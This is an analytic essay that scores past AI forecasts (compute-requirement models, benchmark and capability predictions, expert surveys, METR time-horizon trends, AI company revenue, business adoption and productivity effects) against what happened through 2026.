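Yudkowsky also argued that researchers would not wait decades to afford an enormous training run, but would look for cheaper ways to make AI and find at least one. He suspected that if developers enlarged the GPT design to the size Cotra had calculated, its abilities would level off not far beyond GPT-3's.

That suspicion was wrong about where AI was heading. Developers still train transformers by gradient descent, and the results are far beyond GPT-3. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which partly supports him. But it fell quickly again in 2026, which would not have happened if the design had reached its limit.

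Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has occurred. The LessWrong critic replies that test-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning first, was such a shift. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the last. Progress continued anyway, so a forecast based only on training compute would have left out the reason. Alexander accepts that something changed in 2024, but thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Another LessWrong user estimates that test-time compute is worth about two years of progress, after which adding more soon costs more than hiring a person.

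Davidson anticipated this in 2023, pointing out that the chips used to train a very large model could also run huge numbers of copies of it, and that letting a model reason step by step or choose among many attempts might bring human-level AI forward by about five years. Test-time compute therefore extends the existing method and is not the replacement Yudkowsky expected. But it undermines the idea of a single compute requirement. If a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a bigger one, many combinations of training compute and running compute would be enough for human-level AI.

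The two sides also disagree about how to count algorithmic progress. Researchers count any gain that extra FLOP can't explain as algorithmic efficiency, so almost any invention fits into effective compute, including better reasoning. Alexander's observation that progress has stayed measurable in effective FLOP is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's halving time implied researchers could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, without transformers or any other method newer than 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports his objection because it means a new design doesn't reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor.

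Yudkowsky expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or something better would replace it before 2050. Alexander grants that this was basically right. But his argument would have been right in either case, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for the date and very little for predicting a new method.

### How much of the requirement can be scored?

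Cotra's forecast was clearly wrong in one part, the assumption that better methods could lower the lifetime and short-horizon compute requirements by only about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) by 2100. Measured gains since 2020 already total 2.7 to 4.7 OOMs. These gains are for tasks that models can do today, so the limit could still hold for a transformative model, but there is no longer much reason to expect that.

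The top of her range looks too high, because models do long tasks after training mostly on short steps. If a forecaster drops the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor, the possibility that every anchor is too low, and the 15% of probability on amounts of compute that current models may have passed, the medium-horizon anchor holds three-fifths of the remaining probability. The central estimate would therefore probably stay within about an order of magnitude of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

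Current models are three and a half to five orders of magnitude short of Cotra's central requirement of about 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute. One of them might still prove transformative once businesses have learned to use it. Her requirement would then have been too high by at least that much, a bigger error than her underestimate of algorithmic progress. If nothing transformative appears until effective compute reaches about 10³⁴ FLOP, she was roughly right.

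Even the arrival of transformative AI won't fully settle whether Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement was right. The FLOP used in the training run can be counted, but comparing that count with her number means multiplying it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Suppose a 2030 run uses 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten years of progress at 2.8-fold a year would put the 2020 requirement at 3 × 10³² FLOP, and ten years at sixfold would put it at 6 × 10³⁵. Her median lies between the two. The forecasts of compute requirements and algorithmic efficiency can therefore only be scored together, unless someone works out how much compute a transformative model would have needed with 2020 training methods.

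## How good were forecasts of test scores and capabilities?

Forecasters can predict what models will be able to do without first estimating how much compute it will require. For example, they can forecast next year's score on a mathematics test and check the result within a year.

### The contest of 2021 and the tournament of 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised one of the first contests to forecast AI benchmark scores in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best score on several benchmarks each June until 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The best scores at the time were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

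The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, three years later. They were too optimistic about another of the benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading images.

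Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, set the MATH record. It wrote out its reasoning, answered each question many times and gave the most common answer. With a single answer per question it would have scored 33.6%, so voting added almost 17 points. Nobody had combined these methods on MATH before, so the forecasters had little to extrapolate from.

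The XPT's superforecasters and experts also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a test of understanding long passages, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes. Both groups saw Minerva's result while they were still forecasting. According to the institute's accuracy review of September 2025, superforecasters gave the actual results on these three tests probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

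Participants in the tournament also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

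The superforecasters also expected computing to get cheaper more slowly than it did, and they predicted that the largest training runs would cost less than the largest runs already had. They expected slow change in both inputs and results, so forecasting results directly did not protect them from their mistakes about inputs.

### What the experts said in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. She repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events up to 2023. The 352 experts surveyed in 2016 did very well. Six milestones came earlier than their median date and six later, and only one fell outside their 90% interval. They also gave the right year for the school essay, 2023.

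The experts surveyed in 2022 did much worse. All nine milestones that AI had reached came earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to beat champion poker players in 2027, but it had done so in 2019.

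Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had simply given the same number of years again. If researchers say "about six years" for any task of medium difficulty, they will be right only when such tasks really are six years away, so the success of the 2016 forecasts is weak evidence of skill.

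The largest mistakes were about mathematics. In 2016, experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022, experts expected this in 2037, which brought the date forward by 29 years, more than any other on the list. AI did it by 2026, 11 years before the later forecast. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation.

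The surveys also included two questions about human-level AI that ought to get the same answer. One was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which came after a list of occupations, was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and her colleagues asked both again in late 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year, every task | Median year, every occupation |
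|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date researchers gave for AI being able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two surveys, and they probably changed researchers' minds more than any measurement of inputs did. But two wordings of the question produced dates 69 to 104 years apart, a far larger difference than any event has made. A forecaster who starts from these medians has to choose one wording, and that choice affects the starting date more than the choice of survey year does.

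A newer survey gives a later date than the one from 2023. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters say 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts reach a 50% chance by about 2057. This standard is easier to meet than Grace's because it leaves out physical work, but harder because the panel also has to agree.

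### Four hundred forecasters and five tests

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed people about their predictions for 2025. Epoch AI describes the 421 participants as mostly junior people with some experience of AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The participants predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The last column of the table divides the rise they expected by the rise that occurred.

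| Benchmark | Task | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing problems in real Python projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
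| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The starting scores include results from o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some participants answered before then and started from lower scores, which makes the accuracy of the medians a little more surprising. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

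Some of the participants who guessed too low on Cybench misjudged AI companies rather than models. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants reasoned that scores climb quickly to the top once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast of 88% was slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own runs, so it left almost no room for a single model to fail on problems that another had solved.

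The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models, on a scale from low to critical. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. That doesn't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, and if the three probabilities were right and independent, all three rises would occur about 12% of the time. But the reasoning behind the 30% was clearly wrong. Many participants argued, correctly, that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. However, a model could also reach OpenAI's high level by giving real help to someone with basic training in biology, and that was how models reached it. Epoch AI points to a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

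The same participants underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason the groups did about equally well is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, taken naively, accurate benchmark forecasts suggest human-level AI is on track to arrive in 2030, the participants' median forecast. This inference holds only if their dates were based on their benchmark forecasts.

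The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score its forecasts until the year ends. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, also published her own 2026 forecasts in January, and one of them already looked doubtful by March.

### The acceleration

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks. They then used a fitted curve to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended this trend and predicted that in under five years AI agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

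The time horizon of the best models reached about a working week in less than two years, faster than the older trend of a doubling every seven months predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so the older trend would have taken the best model to eight hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's new measurements put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the older trend was too low by a factor of five and would have reached that level only in March 2028, about 16 months late.

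Progress on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score has grown 90% faster since April 2024, and METR's time horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024. The best ECI score rose by 18 points in the 28 months from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and by 27 points in the next 19 months, to Gemini 3 Pro. Extending the earlier trend would have given a score of about 140 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, and OpenAI's o1 had already passed 140 eleven months earlier.

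The acceleration looked larger after METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so a good part of a measured growth rate depends on which tasks the researchers chose. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that figure still relies on the old estimates for the earliest models.

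Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models covered most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the acceleration in 2024 probably came from the way time horizons measure progress. This can't explain the growth afterwards, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 in November, with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months over a range where difficulty rises faster.

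Forecasters were slow to give up the older trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that started from that trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, and raised it to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress. Cotra put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at 20%. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. A horizon of one working week (40 hours) in November is close to the top of her January range. Her March guess may turn out too high, because getting from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at the current pace.

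The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the same mistake a few months later. It forecast the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, a doubling every seven months, as in the older trend. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so nearly all the progress expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for a horizon of eight hours, which would require progress to slow sharply. If the horizon at 80% has kept doubling every 3.6 months since May, models passed eight hours in about October 2026.

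### Were reasoning models a missing input?

The most obvious possible cause of the change of pace is reinforcement learning, which developers used to train reasoning models, the kind that write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months of scores. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

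The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at this kind of task, but also warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The other three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, so it should help most in these subjects.

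Reinforcement learning may not deserve all the credit. Developers also began to use much more computing per answer at about the same time, and the data can't separate the two effects. The break that Epoch AI found in the ECI is also in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, although a break fitted to so few record-setting models could easily be off by that much.

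The formula for effective compute has no term for reinforcement learning, so any gains from it are counted as algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year when measured with test scores and about threefold a year when measured with pretraining loss. The difference, a factor of about two a year, is a very rough estimate of how much a forecaster misses by counting only pretraining. It is large, but smaller than Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining alone.

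Knowing about the input in advance didn't guarantee a good forecast. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might raise the time horizon to eight hours by about August. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that this hadn't happened. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at 135 days, against 210 historically. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, so he had identified the right cause but was about six months too early. People who ignored that cause and extended the old trend predicted too late a date.

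Reinforcement learning could also have produced a temporary burst of progress. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 30-fold without a larger budget, but one that already spends a third cannot. Growth in reinforcement learning compute should then slow towards the growth of the overall budget. Measurements from November 2026 do not yet show this slowdown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

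### Extrapolating results or adding up inputs

The forecasts for 2025 were good because the new trend was already visible. Participants in the AI Digest survey had seen o1, and many had seen o3, before they answered. Steinhardt's forecasters in 2021 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026 were about equally well informed about the past, but they extrapolated from a trend that had just changed. Extrapolating results over one year works well while developers keep using the same methods but can fail badly in a year when the methods change, and forecasters can't tell from the scores alone which kind of year is coming.

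Models built from inputs don't predict test scores, so they can be compared with extrapolations of test results only roughly, by how far each fell behind actual progress. Cotra's errors about spending and price almost cancelled out by 2025, which leaves her underestimate of algorithmic efficiency, 1.7 to 3.3 orders of magnitude on the estimates that fit her model best. Effective compute grew by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, so after five years her model was one and a half to two and a quarter years behind. METR's extrapolation was 16 months behind after 21 months. By this measure Cotra's model held up better, even though METR's extrapolation used more recent data and covered a much shorter period.

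This is weak evidence, because the lag in effective compute doesn't show whether that compute was enough for any particular skill, and METR's figure depends on which tasks it used. But it does suggest that a trend in results isn't automatically safer to extrapolate than a trend in inputs. Over a single year, extrapolation has the better record, because no other method gave usable numbers. Over five years or more, the only direct forecasts with known outcomes are the survey milestones, and those were less accurate the second time, even though the experts had more information.

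Benchmarks saturate too quickly to test longer-range forecasts. The most informative forecast for 2030 would be about a test already in use, but by 2030 every good model will probably score near the top of it, as good models now do on MATH and MMLU. A forecaster could then predict the score correctly and still be wrong about progress. Time horizon measurements have run into the same problem. From May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because almost no tasks were long enough. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

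Errors in the estimated human times affect the length of METR's time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's growth rate more than the claim that models now do a week's work.

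In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to the suite and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Models did poorly on the new judgment tasks. METR staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

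*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's performance on their own projects. Time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from the ECI, were 33 times as long as the ones measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's.

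METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, and most paid work doesn't. Naam's ratios reflect this difference, which extrapolated test scores leave out, so they don't show that METR measured badly. If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on the tests, doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly at real work, in which case the gap will keep growing.

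Cotra thinks the time horizon may stop being a useful measure. One person has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a week or two, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with other copies of the model managing the work. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. If it works even partly, a forecast that assumes AI can't do long projects until its horizon reaches a year will be too late.

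## How good were forecasts of adoption, revenue and economic effects?

A model that does well on tests changes the economy only when people use it, and test scores don't show how many do. Forecasts of personal use, business use, revenue and productivity have to be scored separately, though forecasters often combine them into a single adoption rate. Employees can use a chatbot without their company knowing, a company can pay for subscriptions that nobody opens, and a team can use AI every day without producing more.

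### How many people and businesses use AI?

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. In a survey of executives, 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. All three figures can be right because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and adopt AI most often. Only 12% of the workforce used generative AI daily.

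Forecasts of personal use have mostly been about who would use AI, not how many people would. Economists gave occupations and tasks "exposure scores" based on how much of the work AI seemed able to do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores with actual use. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted. These gaps matter because economists also use exposure to forecast growth.

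Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with actual use six months later. Firms first overestimated their use, then underestimated it, and then came close. According to the trade site TechInformed, in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

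The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the forecasts were, on average, within two percentage points of actual use. That is a wide margin, because use rose only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge their own plans, but one good forecast after two errors in opposite directions could also be luck.

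Businesses' more recent forecasts of their own AI use look slightly low. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. By early October the rate of AI use was 24.6%, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Expectations are still a useful early signal. EIG, an American research group, noticed that they began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use did.

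The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice, which makes longer-term forecasts hard to score. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, and reported use almost doubled as a result. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large companies starting to abandon AI. On the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. On 19 October, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

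Other measures give much higher rates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only businesses in Ramp's sample and miss free tools. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation used AI regularly. A forecast that half of companies would use AI by 2026 would therefore be right on the Ramp and McKinsey measures but wrong on the Census Bureau's.

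Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had added anything to operating profit, and that share has stayed flat. The result is weaker than it seems because respondents estimate the gain themselves and any gain counts, however small.

### Revenue: a forecast half the size of the result

At the end of 2024, participants in the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue, or run rate, extends recent sales to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than sales over the past twelve months. The median forecast of $16 billion was 0.28 OOM below the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

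Some of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Revenue then grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

How much of the error came from the old starting figure depends on how participants used it. Their median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the starting figure of $4.7 billion. If they expected 3.4-fold growth in one year, starting from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The old figure would then explain 0.13 OOM of the error, a little under half, and underestimated growth would explain the rest. But if they noticed that the figure dated from August, they would have allowed for sixteen months of growth. Growing 3.4-fold in sixteen months is equivalent to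 2.5-fold a year, which also gives $16 billion from $6.4 billion, so the old figure would explain none of the error.

Participants' written explanations point to something in between. Many extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, and threefold growth from the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion. Their growth assumptions therefore account for at least half of the error, and probably more. Epoch AI also considered whether participants had confused the run rate with total sales for the year, but only two of the 33 explanations clearly did.

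Participants were also too confident. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true revenue, the lowest share for any question where Epoch AI reports intervals. Forecasters outside the survey made similar errors. Seven forecasters who answered the same question on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) had a median of $15.7 billion. In February 2025, nine forecasters from a Harvard student group, also on Metaculus, had a median of $18.2 billion.

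Growth was even faster in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Even a forecast that corrected the previous error by extending 2025's growth of 4.7-fold a year would have given only about $74 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by then, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

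These figures are somewhat inflated because Anthropic records the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI records only its own share. But this can't explain the error in the 2025 forecast. Even without half of Anthropic's $9 billion, the three companies would have had about $26 billion.

You and Bye suggest two explanations for the acceleration. The first is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful at the end of 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and that growth will slow once most potential customers have them. Growth slowed in a similar way after ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold to about $1 billion a year in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024. The second is that each improvement in capability opens a new market, so growth will continue for as long as models improve. Growth within 2026 may already have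 slowed, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to rely on this apparent slowdown.

### Do AI tools save time?

Programmers and outside experts both predicted that AI coding tools would save time in METR's 2025 trial, but the tools slowed the programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, while economists expected 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The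 tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The programmers did not notice the slowdown, and after the study they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. The projects were large, with strict standards for new code, and the programmers already knew them well, so the result may not apply to beginners or new projects. Becker and colleagues also did not treat it as a forecast for later models.

A second trial, from August 2025, gave a different but less reliable answer. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the original study, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The main problem was that many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and others refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the true saving is probably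 larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

The programmers originally forecast a 24% time saving, close to the 18% that METR measured for them with later tools. Their forecast may have been about right but a year or so early. However, the interval around METR's estimate runs from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, so the agreement could easily be chance.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't really need. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown, and forecast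 2.5 times for March 2027.

These answers may overstate the gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The forecast for 2027 should probably be lowered for the same reason, but nobody knows by how much.

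METR's newest study design avoids asking people to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them a model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released four months apart. Since everyone had a model, the pilot doesn't measure how much AI speeds people up compared with working without it. It also used a single task whose result a computer can check, which is the kind of work where models have improved most.

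Faster individual work does not automatically produce more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote more code, but with AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the result as much more code without a matching increase in new software. A forecaster who applies a measured time saving to a whole company will therefore overestimate its output unless the company can also check the extra work.

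### The whole economy

Two well-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by more than a factor of twenty. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, and raise world GDP by 7%. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, by at most about 0.7% in total over ten years.

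Acemoglu started from existing exposure scores, which implied that AI could affect about a fifth of the work in the economy. He assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed an average cost saving of about 15% on those tasks, based on early experiments, which gives an overall cost saving of about 0.7%. Goldman Sachs also started from exposure, but assumed that much more of the exposed work would change and that displaced workers would find other productive jobs.

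Neither forecast can be scored properly yet. Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast period begins only once adoption is widespread, and three-quarters of American businesses still report no use of AI. The national accounts also have no separate entry for AI, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, so its researchers have to look for indirect signs. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had raised productivity after Robert Solow joked that the effect was missing from the statistics.

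*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, a third of Goldman Sachs's rate and nearly seven times Acemoglu's. Their experience so far is closer to Acemoglu's forecast.

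Expectations like these have a mixed record. Highfill and Samuels also studied businesses that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 and told the Census Bureau why. Industries whose firms mainly wanted to expand their range of products later had faster productivity growth. Adopting AI to automate labour did not lead to a significant fall in labour's contribution to output. Other studies find stronger links but can't show what caused them. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, found that output grew faster where workers in a given state and industry reported more AI use. The pattern disappeared when the paper used the Census Bureau's figures for whole industries instead.

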